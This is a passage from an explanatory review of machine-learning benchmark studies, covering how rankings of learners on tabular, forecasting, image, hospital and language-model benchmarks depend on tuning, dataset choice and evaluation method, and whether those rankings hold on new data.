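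The forest reached more than 90% of the best learner's accuracy on 102 of the 121 datasets. Its mean accuracy was 82.0%, while the best learner on each dataset averaged 86.9%. This gap of 4.9 points probably exaggerates how much accuracy would be lost by using the forest everywhere, because the highest of 179 scores is partly luck. If 20 learners with a true accuracy of 80% made independent mistakes on 100 test examples, the highest score would typically be about 87%. Real learners tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but some of the datasets were tiny, which increases it, and one had only ten examples.

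*Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) disputed both the procedure and the conclusion. On most datasets, the original researchers had chosen each learner's settings by its accuracy on half of the examples, then included that half in the final test. They had also left failed runs out of the averages, so the learners' averages covered slightly different datasets. On the datasets that all of the top eight learners completed, the extreme learning machine had the highest mean accuracy, 81.84%, just ahead of a random forest with 81.78%. However, it had failed on seven datasets, more than any of the other seven learners.

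The random forest's lead over the support vector machine almost disappeared. The forest won on 56 datasets and lost on 55. When Wainberg and colleagues added up the differences in accuracy, the forest's wins came to 220.4 percentage points and its losses to 219.6, an average lead of 0.007 points. A Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.8. The team did not rerun the experiment with clean test data, so it remains unknown whether the flawed tuning changed the ranking.

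The large differences between learners are much more reliable. Simple versions of naive Bayes had average ranks above 100, and a learner that always predicts the most common class had an average rank of 154.6. The one-feature rules that Holte had found nearly as accurate as C4.5 on 16 datasets had an average accuracy of 63.3% here, compared with 76.2% for a version of C4.5.

Even with 121 datasets, the top ranks depended on which problems were included. On the 55 datasets with two classes, a committee of small neural networks had the best average rank, and the forest that won overall came fifth. Results also depended on the software. The same kind of support vector machine had an average rank of 36.8 in one implementation and 52.6 in another, a larger gap than the one between the best forest and the best neural network.

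### Boosted trees against neural networks

For tabular data, the argument soon moved to boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual versions. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) used 47 datasets and tried up to 400 settings per learner, according to *TabArena*.

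McElfresh and colleagues (2023) compared 19 learners, with up to 30 settings each, on a much larger collection, which *TabArena* counts as 196 datasets. CatBoost came first, but on many datasets the trees and the networks performed almost equally, or light tuning of the trees mattered more than the choice between the two. On TabZilla, the benchmark this study produced, a plain neural network later beat all the original results after more thorough tuning. Rankings of learners therefore depend partly on how well each one was tuned.

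*TabArena* tried to test every learner at its best. Its first edition, in 2025, compared 16 learners on 51 datasets. The researchers ran most of them with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives, which took about 15 years of computing time. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several tuned versions of the same learner.

With tuning alone, CatBoost came first. With ensembles, the neural network TabM came first, followed by LightGBM and another network, RealMLP, and CatBoost fell to fourth. Someone comparing trees with networks in 2025 could therefore find either one better on the same 51 datasets, depending on how much computing they used.

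### Pretrained models for tables

A third kind of learner, the pretrained tabular model, has since overtaken both. It is trained once, usually on artificial tables generated by random formulas. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI on its own models, explains that such a network approximates the best possible predictions for the distribution its training tables came from. It works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the training tables. In terms of Wolpert's inner product, the makers choose a problem distribution and train a network to align with it.

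In the first edition of *TabArena*, the pretrained model TabPFNv2 led by a wide margin, but only on the 33 datasets small enough for it. Later versions removed most of the size limits. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that by May the new version won more than 80% of its comparisons with tuned ensembles of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by the company Prior Labs, reported first place among 89 methods on TabArena and on six other benchmarks. The table shows how often the leading version lost on four of these seven benchmarks. The percentages are shares of training/test splits, with each dataset weighted equally.

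| Benchmark | Lost to the strongest pretrained rival | Lost to the strongest other learner |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 43% | 4% |
| TALENT (300 datasets) | 20% | 9% |
| BeyondArena | 17% | 21% |
| STRABLE (tables with text) | 2% | 2% |

On TabArena, pretrained models now dominate conventional learners, the best of which wins only one split in 25. No pretrained model dominates the others, though, and the leader beats its closest rival only moderately more than half the time. The 2% on STRABLE is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison includes only methods from the benchmark's original paper and none of the pretrained models released since.

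BeyondArena includes harder conditions, such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data or for a later period. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still score highest on its grouped data, time-ordered data and very large tables. *TabPFN-3.5* notes that the time-ordered tables also tend to be large, and that its model matches the ensembles on grouped and time-ordered data when tables with more than 100,000 rows are excluded. A bank with millions of dated transactions would therefore have good reason not to choose the model with the best overall score.

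By 16 November 2026, TabArena's official leaderboard had grown to 109 entries, and the model Seldon, released that month, was fourth. The top twelve entries all used their default settings, so tuning no longer decides which models lead. Speed may be a better reason to choose among them. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the ten best entries' prediction times for 1,000 rows range from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds.

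### Forecasting

In forecasting, large comparisons first cast doubt on whether any model was the best. For their 2025 position paper *There Are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the set-up or the accuracy measure undermined the apparent progress of newer models. This agrees with the 13-method study described earlier.

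The ranking has become clearer since pretrained forecasting models appeared. *fev-bench* compares 21 models on 100 tasks from 96 datasets, covering energy, retail, health and other fields. Chronos-2 leads with an average win rate of 91.4%, followed by TiRex with 83.3% and TimesFM-2.5 with 79.6%. The best combination of classical statistical methods has 45.5%. The win rate is the average share of rivals that a model beats on a task, not the share of tasks on which it ranks first. Chronos-2 therefore has an average rank of about 2.7, with one or two of its 20 rivals typically beating it on any given task.

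To test the ranking, the researchers drew 1,000 new sets of 100 tasks from the original 100, with repeats allowed. Chronos-2's lead over every other model was statistically significant, but second place remained undecided between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. Giving each field equal weight hardly changed the ranking. Some of Chronos-2's lead comes from using extra information, such as weather forecasts or planned promotions, which most of the other pretrained models do not use. On the 42 tasks where such information changes over time, Chronos-2's error is 47.0% lower than that of a simple seasonal forecast when it uses the information and 40.9% lower when it does not.

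Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared six pretrained models with four classical methods on 30 datasets and found a more even split. When the classical methods could use all the training data, the best pretrained model beat the best classical method on 18 datasets and lost on 12. Some differences were large, in both directions. On pedestrian counts, the best pretrained model had an error of 0.381, compared with 1.291 for the best classical method. On M3-Monthly, a set of monthly series, the pretrained model's error was 2.061 and the classical method's was 0.602.

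Three features of the study help explain why its result is less one-sided than *fev-bench*'s. It uses older models, such as Chronos-Bolt, which has a win rate of only 67.0% on fev-bench. It also averages the many series in some collections into one, which may suit different methods than the original series would. Finally, it compares the best of six models with the best of four classical methods on each dataset, with both chosen after the results were known. A user has to choose beforehand, and no classical method was best on most datasets. ARIMA was the best of the four on 11, repeating the last season on 7, and the other two on 6 each.

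Tuning did little to improve the pretrained models. A common method of adjusting them to each dataset reduced the error by more than 5% on three datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11. Jerome and Simon did not tune the classical methods, which might have won on more than 12 datasets with better settings.

### An average lead and a single dataset

Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested how consistent the leads on ten public leaderboards are across datasets. For each pair among the top 20 models, the one with the better mean score had to pass three tests: its average lead had to exceed a fifth of the lead's standard deviation across datasets, it had to win on more than 60% of datasets, and it had to stay ahead when any fifth of the datasets was removed. On three parts of TabArena, as it stood in December 2025, between 58% and 61% of pairs failed at least one test. On a forecasting benchmark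 with 72 datasets, 62% failed when the score was the absolute error and 75% when it was the squared error.

Some of these failures result more from the tests than from the learners. The leaderboard lists the default, tuned and ensemble versions of a learner as separate entries, so some pairs are bound to be close. The stability test removes the datasets that most favour the leader, which shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is likely. For the 13 regression datasets, Oh averages errors in each problem's own units, so one dataset with large numbers can decide the result. If a single dataset decided every comparison, the average lead would always be 1/√13, or about 0.28, of the lead's standard deviation across datasets. Oh reports an average ratio of 0.28, with very little variation between pairs.

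Oh also argues that adding more tasks does not solve the problem, and on this point the argument is mathematically correct. Testing on more datasets gives a more precise estimate of A's average lead over B, but it does not make A win on a larger share of them. The table assumes that A's lead follows a bell curve across datasets, and uses the formula of Boulesteix and colleagues for the number of datasets needed to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

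| A's average lead, as a share of its standard deviation | Datasets needed to detect it | Share of datasets on which A loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 31% |
| 0.2 | about 155 | 42% |

Leads that only a very large comparison can detect are therefore the least useful for choosing an algorithm for a single dataset. In the last row, a researcher could test A and B on 155 datasets, correctly conclude that A is better on average, and still expect B to win on two of the next five.

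A large comparison is still useful to someone who must choose without testing. It can rule out learners that do badly almost everywhere and identify a good default, such as a random forest in 2014 or a pretrained model for an ordinary table today. Someone who has time to test can do better by trying the default and a few different kinds of learner on held-out data from their own problem. Learners that rank lower overall can also improve results when combined with the leaders. In the first edition of *TabArena*, a simulated ensemble drawing on all the learners beat each of them individually.

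## Whether rankings hold on new datasets

A large comparison ranks learners on the datasets it includes. To test whether the ranking holds elsewhere, researchers run the same learners on data that was not used to produce it and compare the two rankings. Most of these tests use photographs, because ImageNet was the standard benchmark for image classifiers for about a decade.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the strongest case that rankings hold on new datasets. He accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers game them and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. Machine-learning researchers put their test data online and competed on it for years, against statisticians' advice to keep such data locked away, yet the field made real progress. Hardt argues that this worked because models usually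 keep the same order on a new dataset, although a model's accuracy on one dataset poorly predicts its accuracy on another, even a similar one. He therefore calls rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

### The same models on new photographs

The rebuilt ImageNet test set mentioned earlier comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, on which existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points. The losses on both test sets followed a simple pattern. On CIFAR-10,

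new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

A model that scored 93% on the old test gets about 84.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 97% gets about 91.2%, so a 4-point lead grows to almost 7 points. On ImageNet, leads grew by a factor of 1.11.

The later models lost less accuracy on new images than the earlier ones did. Many researchers had suspected that years of competition on one public test set had tuned models to its particular images, but in that case the later models should have lost more.

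The order changed slightly at the top. The model ranked first on ImageNet fell to third, and the model ranked fourth rose to first. This change means little, because their original accuracies were 82.9% and 82.5%, and both scored 72.2% on the new photographs. Further down, ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th.

Recht and colleagues tested already-trained models on new examples of the same categories, so their result covers only one problem. Scores can drop sharply even when the categories stay the same. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching web captions, and models trained on the original did much worse on the new version. They attribute the drop to the fact that ImageNet's makers looked at the photographs when selecting them, which favours stereotypical pictures of each category.

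### Retraining on very different pictures

Testing a claim about learning algorithms requires retraining them on other data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) did this with a dataset they made as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size. They took 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet categories and, for each one, picked the 1,000 pictures from a huge web collection according to how well the caption matched the noun's definition. Nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets' pictures apart was right 97% of the time.

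They then trained nine well-known architectures (designs for a network's layers) from scratch, starting with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They fixed in advance how many training settings they would try for each network, because an experimenter who knows the expected ranking might keep adjusting the training until the results match it.

The nine architectures finished in the same order on both datasets, although their accuracies ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and only from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Two random orderings of nine would match about once in 360,000 tries. The gains relative to AlexNet were also similar. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each accuracy by AlexNet's, the ratios for the two datasets fell close to a line with a slope of 1.01.

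The exact match probably involved some luck. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that their procedure cannot separate models whose error bars overlap, and some of the nine models have similar scores. In Recht and colleagues' tests, ResNet-152, Inception v3 and DenseNet-161 scored within 1.2 points of one another on the original ImageNet photographs.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le found a less uniform pattern in an earlier paper, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018). They compared 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets, including food, cars, aircraft and textures. The table shows the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

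| How the networks learned the new task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Kept their ImageNet features and trained only a final step | 0.99 |
| Started from ImageNet training and adjusted everything (fine-tuning) | 0.96 |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| From scratch, the five datasets with more than 10,000 training examples | 0.86 |
| From scratch, the seven smaller datasets | 0.29 |

In the first two rows, a network's score depends partly on what it learned from ImageNet. Only the last three rows test the architecture alone, and in those rows ImageNet accuracy predicted performance well only on the larger datasets.

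Training details also mattered. When Kornblith and colleagues used networks that other researchers had published, the 0.99 in the first row fell to 0.37. Those researchers had used different safeguards against overfitting, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed accuracy on the new tasks by about as much as the gap between the best and worst architectures. The ImageNet ranking therefore carried over reliably only for architectures trained the same way.

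### Image datasets that change the order

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, drew 500 architectures at random from one broad family, all needing about the same amount of computation. They trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The table gives Spearman's correlation, the correlation between the architectures' ranks on ImageNet and their ranks on each other dataset. The last column uses a cut-down ImageNet with a number of categories closer to the other dataset's.

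| Dataset | Categories | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles in a museum collection | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

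The average correlation with the full ImageNet was only 0.19. On the power-line and natural-scene datasets, architectures that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly, so choosing one by its ImageNet score would be worse than choosing at random. The result on the concrete dataset is less informative, because nearly every network was almost perfect and their scores differed too little to rank them well.

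The training was short and basic, and most networks had errors of 18% to 40% on CIFAR-10, compared with under 6% for well-trained networks of a similar kind. Tuggener and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 part with about six times as much training. The best errors fell below 10%, but the correlation with ImageNet did not improve.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on images that people had collected to solve practical problems. The six tasks were identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, grading diabetic eye disease, locating proteins in microscope images, detecting skin cancer, diagnosing cassava leaf disease and classifying land use in satellite images.

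Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy clearly did better on the practical tasks. Among the networks above 70% on ImageNet, the correlations between accuracy on ImageNet and on the practical tasks were only 0.05 to 0.44. On four of the six tasks, 10 more points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less. On the other two, the gain was about 1 point for camera traps and 3 points for proteins.

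A task that is too easy would produce the same flat line. This explains the result for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5%. The eye-disease task still had room for improvement, since extra data and more varied training images raised scores even though newer architectures did not.

### Hospital records

In September 2026, Pollet and McDermott ran a similar test on patient records (*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*). They used coding agents to rebuild 12 published algorithms in a common format, then trained the algorithms on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-IV and NWICU. For each collection, they wrote ten clinically meaningful tasks, such as predicting death or organ failure. They also generated ten random tasks, which involved predicting whether an arbitrary recorded event would happen within an arbitrary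 period.

This gave four sets of tasks, each with its own ranking of the 12 algorithms. Any two rankings agreed on the order of 76% to 92% of the 66 pairs of algorithms, so between 5 and 16 pairs changed order (a Kendall's tau of about 0.52 to 0.84). The rankings from the two collections' random tasks agreed on 92% of pairs, and those from the random and clinical tasks within MIMIC-IV agreed on 91%.

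The same algorithm, a version of boosted trees that uses millions of features, came first in all four rankings, and the same three algorithms came last. Most of the changes in rank were among those in the middle. Researchers who only want to know which of two algorithms tends to be better may therefore not need doctors to design every test.

However, the comparison between hospitals uses only two datasets, both from hospital and intensive care, and Pollet and McDermott call their conclusions about other datasets preliminary. They also did not systematically repeat training with different random seeds, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

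### Language models with equal preparation

Hardt does not extend his claim to benchmarks that rank language models on many tasks at once. One difficulty is that developers train these models on different and often secret collections of text, some of which resembles the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because it was trained on more of this text. To correct for this, they propose fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing it.

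In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. It raised the average tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means they agreed on about 88% of pairs of models, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the largest outlier, a question-answering test called NQ-Open, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement between related benchmarks with a method that needs no training examples.

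Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that fine-tuning reveals this agreement rather than creating it. Among models that had not been trained to follow instructions, those that predicted text better before any fine-tuning also tended to rank higher afterwards.

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes many pairs easy to order. Today's leading models are much larger than any in the study. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. A ranking after fine-tuning is useful mainly to people who plan to fine-tune. Anyone who will use a model without fine-tuning it still has to rely on rankings with an average tau of 0.52.

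### How far apart the learners are

These studies may disagree because some compared learners whose scores were far apart, while others compared learners with similar scores, whose order changes easily, like that of the near-ties described earlier. The same new dataset could preserve the order of nine architectures spread over 28 points, as in ImageNot, and change the order of nine that are within a point of each other.

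Several results fit this explanation. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) ranks 21 speech-recognition models on 50 languages, then repeatedly redraws the languages and speakers. Of the 210 pairs of models, 183 kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws, and the models in the other 27 pairs were never more than four places apart. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' scores on ImageNet's original labels with their scores on corrected ones. The two sets of scores are strongly linked among the weaker half of the models, but less strongly among the better ones.

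The gaps also explain part of Fang and colleagues' result, since the correlation was strong across all 19 networks but weak among the better ones. But comparing only close rivals makes the points scatter more widely around the line without making the line flatter, and on most of the practical tasks the line was almost flat. Kornblith and colleagues' networks covered a similarly narrow range, and their correlation after fine-tuning was still 0.96. That figure is an average over 12 datasets, which smooths out the peculiarities of each, but Fang and colleagues also found a strong correlation when they repeated the CIFAR-10 part with their own procedure.

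Small gaps cannot explain Tuggener and colleagues' negative correlations either, because near-ties pull a correlation towards zero, not below it. When the team trained two of their architectures 250 times each, the two sets of errors hardly overlapped, so the differences between architectures were not just chance.

How the learners differ seems to matter more here. The nine architectures in the ImageNot study kept their ImageNet order on CIFAR-10, within error bars, while Tuggener and colleagues' 500 had a correlation of −0.10 between the two datasets. Since the datasets were the same, the contrast must come from the learners or how the researchers trained them. The nine famous architectures include a decade of improvements, many of which probably help with most images. The 500 random ones share the same building blocks and computing budget, and differ mainly in how they divide that budget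 between depth and width. The best division depends on the dataset. The best networks for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for power lines and natural scenes had fewer than ten.

### How alike the problems are

Fang and colleagues measured how much the images in each dataset differ statistically from ImageNet's. Their practical datasets differed more from ImageNet than the 12 that Kornblith and colleagues had used, all of which came from the web. On four of the six practical datasets, a network's average score on the other practical tasks predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did, which shows that the practical datasets also had something in common.

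Datasets that look similar don't reliably produce the same ranking, though. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, but they gained the most of the six tasks from better ImageNet networks. Photographs of cassava leaves look much more like ImageNet's and gained almost nothing. In 2022, Liao and colleagues listed measuring similarity between datasets as an open problem and noted that statistical distances often fail to capture what researchers mean by similarity.

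Tuggener and colleagues found that the number of categories was a better guide to whether rankings would hold. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photographs, but only CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, had a positive correlation with ImageNet. The museum beetle dataset, with 291 categories, had the highest correlation. Using versions of ImageNet with fewer categories raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. Cutting categories also removes photographs, so the researchers also tested a version with all 1,000 categories but only ten photographs of each. This raised the correlation much less, which suggests that the number of categories mattered more than the amount of data.

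This largely reconciles their result with ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt changed the subjects, the source and the labelling, but kept 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. They conclude that there may be nothing special about ImageNet except its scale and diversity. A version of ImageNot with two or ten categories would be a harder test of whether the ranking holds.

In the hospital study, rankings agreed more when the tasks were similar. When Pollet and McDermott compared the rankings for single tasks across the two collections, the average tau was 0.60 for tasks about the same medical concept and 0.44 for tasks about different ones. The language-model results suggest that unequal preparation can hide such a pattern. Without fine-tuning, the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 with each other, lower than their average of 0.64 with tests of common sense. After fine-tuning, their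 tau with each other was 0.84, and their average with the common-sense tests was 0.72.

### The whole order or only the winner

Kendall's tau gives a change of winner no extra weight. If the best of 61 models falls to last place and the others keep their order, only 60 of the 1,830 pairs change and tau is still 0.93. The same data could therefore look reassuring in a study that reports correlations and alarming in one that checks whether the winner changed. The changes of winner within a single suite, described earlier, are partly of this kind.

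But the winner can be the most stable part of a ranking. In the hospital study, all four rankings had the same winner, even though some pairs of rankings disagreed on up to a quarter of comparisons. In the speech study, the top model stayed first in 99% of the draws. The winner changed on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, where the leaders were practically tied.

The distinction between keeping the same order and keeping the same winner explains little of the disagreement between the image studies. Tuggener and colleagues found that some of the best architectures on ImageNet did extremely badly on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of power lines and natural scenes, so neither the order nor the winner carried over.

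Whether a study compares averages or single tasks matters more. Pollet and McDermott's figures of 76% to 92% come from comparing averages over ten tasks. When they checked each task against the average ranking of its own set, they found 8% to 11% of the comparisons reversed on random tasks and 15% to 17% on clinical ones. A hospital predicting one outcome would therefore find the average ranking wrong for about one pair of algorithms in six, even if its patients were just like those in the study.

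## Choosing datasets that represent the intended problems

Researchers almost never have a list of the target population from which to draw datasets at random, so they have proposed several other ways to choose them.

### Writing the rules first

The simplest proposal is to state which problems a comparison is about, turn that statement into inclusion rules, and use every available dataset that meets them. A researcher who fixes the rules before running any learner cannot drop a dataset because the wrong learner won on it. Eimer and colleagues make a related point about hypotheses in the guidelines of COSEAL, a research network on choosing and configuring algorithms. They warn against setting out to show that "our method is better", and ask researchers to specify where, how and why their method works.

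The OpenML suites are the best-known example of published rules. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2017) gave a few rules for the first suite. Its successor, OpenML-CC18, has more rules because the first suite included some datasets that were too easy and others that were really time series. OpenML-CC18 has 72 tasks, from all the verified, openly licensed datasets on OpenML up to mid-2018 that met the rules. OpenML's *Benchmarking* page gives the reason for each rule. The table lists the main rules, with examples of what they exclude.

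| Rule | Compilers' reason | Examples of excluded problems |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 100,000 examples | Enough data to test on, but not too much to train on quickly | Small patient studies, a large bank's transactions |
| At most 5,000 features | Some learners become very slow | Many gene-activity datasets |
| Rarest class more than 5% of the size of the commonest | Always predicting the commonest class should not pay off | Most fraud detection |
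| No time order or repeated subjects | These need special training/test splits | Next year's loan defaults, patients with several visits |
| No sparse data | Some software handles it badly | Texts stored as word counts |
| No perfect score for a single feature or a decision tree | The dataset is too easy to separate learners | Problems with a simple, exact rule |

Most of these reasons concern what is practical for the experimenter. The suite therefore covers medium-sized, fairly balanced problems that standard software can handle, not the problems of any particular group of users. OpenML calls the rule on class balance the most debatable. With two classes, it excludes any problem in which the rarer class is less than about 4.8% of the examples.

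The rule in the last row depends on results. Leaving out datasets on which all learners tie does not change the winner, but it exaggerates the lead. If A and B tie on half of all problems and A leads by 4 points on the rest, A's average lead is 2 points overall and 4 points on a suite without the ties. But a dataset that a decision tree solves perfectly may still be hard for other learners, and removing it can only take wins or ties away from the tree. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites* also describes rules as being refined repeatedly, and during this process the people compiling a suite can look up existing results on the candidate tasks. Those compiling a general suite have less reason to misuse this freedom than someone promoting a new learner, but they can still see results before the rules are final.

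Researchers often narrow a suite further when they use it. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) left out some OpenML-CC18 tasks because of time constraints or technical problems. The omitted tasks all had relatively many features or examples. *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) kept only the tasks within the limits of the original TabPFN. Neither paper's results describe the population of tasks that the suite's rules define.

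Later suites give more weight to users' needs. BeyondArena, the suite in *Beyond IID*, accepts time-ordered data, grouped data, and tables with as few as 100 training examples. Each task must represent a real application that a practitioner would solve with a learning algorithm for tabular data. Deciding which tasks qualify requires judgement, and two careful compilers could disagree. *TabArena* addresses this by publishing notes on each dataset considered, so that critics can challenge individual decisions.

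*TabBioMed* (2026) defines its scope by field, biomedicine, rather than by data format. This makes the target population much clearer, but practical limits still narrow it. The largest dataset has about 5.5 million rows, but the main comparison trains on at most 10,000 rows per dataset. Its ranking is therefore better evidence for a small clinical study than for a national health register.

Inclusion rules determine which datasets are eligible, but not how common each kind of problem is among them. If 40 of the 50 eligible datasets are small but most of the users' problems are large, the average score mainly reflects performance on small datasets.

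### Small subsets that keep the full ranking

Large suites are expensive to run, so researchers often test on a few of the datasets. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, by Gusev and Zaytsev, studies how to choose those few so that they rank models as the whole pool does. Its main method, farthest-first selection, works as follows:

1. Describe each dataset with numbers that do not depend on the models under comparison. For time series, these can be the dataset's size and class balance, 22 summary statistics of the series, or the scores of a few very cheap learners.
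2. Pick the dataset farthest from the average of the pool.
3. Add the dataset whose nearest neighbour among those already picked is farthest away. Repeat until the subset is large enough.
4. Run the models on the subset, average their ranks, and compare the resulting order with the order on the full pool.

Suppose five datasets have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their average is 3.2, so the method starts with 10, then adds 0, then 3. A random choice of three datasets would miss the unusual one 40% of the time.

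Gusev and Zaytsev tested the method on existing results from three fields. In each of 200 trials, the method chose from a random 80% of the pool. The table gives Kendall's tau between each subset's ranking and the full ranking, averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets.

| Field | Datasets | Models | Random subsets | Farthest-first subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
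| Language tasks | 57 | 31 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For time series, the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from about 10% to 8%. The paper's most striking result is a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between the ranking on five well-chosen time-series datasets and the full ranking, but random subsets also do quite well. The figures for farthest-first selection are also somewhat optimistic, because they use whichever description of the datasets worked best. Someone with a new pool would have to choose a description without knowing the full ranking.

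The gain is also less reliable for finding the best model. The paper reports the mean reciprocal rank, which is normally 1 if the true best model comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. On the language tasks, this averaged 0.64 for random subsets and only 0.44 for the farthest-first subsets in the table. Another method, which groups the datasets and picks the most typical one from each group, reached 0.69. A user who only wants to find the best model might therefore prefer typical datasets to extreme ones.

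How well selection works depends on how accurate the descriptions are. In an experiment with artificial results, Gusev and Zaytsev controlled how closely the descriptions reflected whatever determined the models' ranks. Farthest-first selection reduced the typical error in a model's average rank from 2.1 places to 1.1 when the descriptions were accurate, but only from 2.2 to 2.1 when they were mostly noise.

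They also prove that the error shrinks as the subset spreads over the pool, assuming that a model's performance changes smoothly with the dataset's features. The proof is no guide to how many datasets to use. It limits the distance from any dataset to the nearest selected one to

2Δ/(t^(1/p) − 1),

where Δ is the greatest distance between two datasets in the pool, t the number selected and p the number of features. The distance can never exceed Δ anyway, and the formula gives a smaller value only when t is greater than 3ᵖ. For 22 features, that is more than 31 billion datasets.

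Gusev and Zaytsev judge a subset by how closely it reproduces the ranking of algorithms on the full pool of datasets, so even a perfect subset would inherit every skew in that pool. They explicitly leave the wider distribution of datasets out of their study. Their method saves computing time once researchers have a pool they trust.

### Comparisons by people with no method to promote

Even a well-chosen suite can mislead if the people using it want a particular result. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013), Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster searched about 5,100 articles from seven journals and found 55 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 reported that it did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

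Developers can favour their own method without being dishonest. They may adjust it repeatedly to the datasets they test on, or look harder for bugs when it does badly than when a rival does. Journals add to the problem if they publish only successes. Suppose ten teams try the same useless idea, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one team will have an improvement to publish.

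Boulesteix and colleagues call a comparison neutral if it meets three conditions:

- Its main purpose is the comparison, not the introduction of a new method.
- Its authors are reasonably neutral.
- They choose the methods, datasets and measures of performance in a rational way.

One recommendation is to sample datasets from a collection that represents the field of interest. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* adds that a neutral team should collectively have about equal experience with every method. It concedes that this is very hard, but cites a comparison of two curve-fitting methods whose authors included experts on both.

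The survey does not measure how much neutrality reduces bias. If authors and journals do not publish failures, all 43 papers on new methods could favour those methods even if each comparison was fair. The number of datasets was also similar in the 12 neutral studies and the papers on new methods, and the median was only five. Neutral researchers usually use the same public collections as everyone else, so their suites can have the same gaps.

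Papers on new methods also compare older methods with one another, and the authors have little stake in those results. Boulesteix and colleagues considered collecting them, but warned that authors may have chosen settings for the older methods less carefully than for their own.

### Datasets held back until the method is final

Developers can reduce the bias in their own comparisons by setting some datasets aside. They use the rest to design and tune the method, and run it on the held-back datasets only after finalising every detail. Eimer and colleagues recommend such a final test.

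Trying many versions of a learner on the same datasets and picking the best can produce a false lead. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on ten datasets, and none is truly better or worse than the rival. If each version's lead has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets, its average over ten datasets has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the versions are independent, the best will typically appear to lead by about 3 points, but its expected lead on ten fresh datasets is zero. Real versions resemble one another, which makes the false lead smaller but does not remove it.

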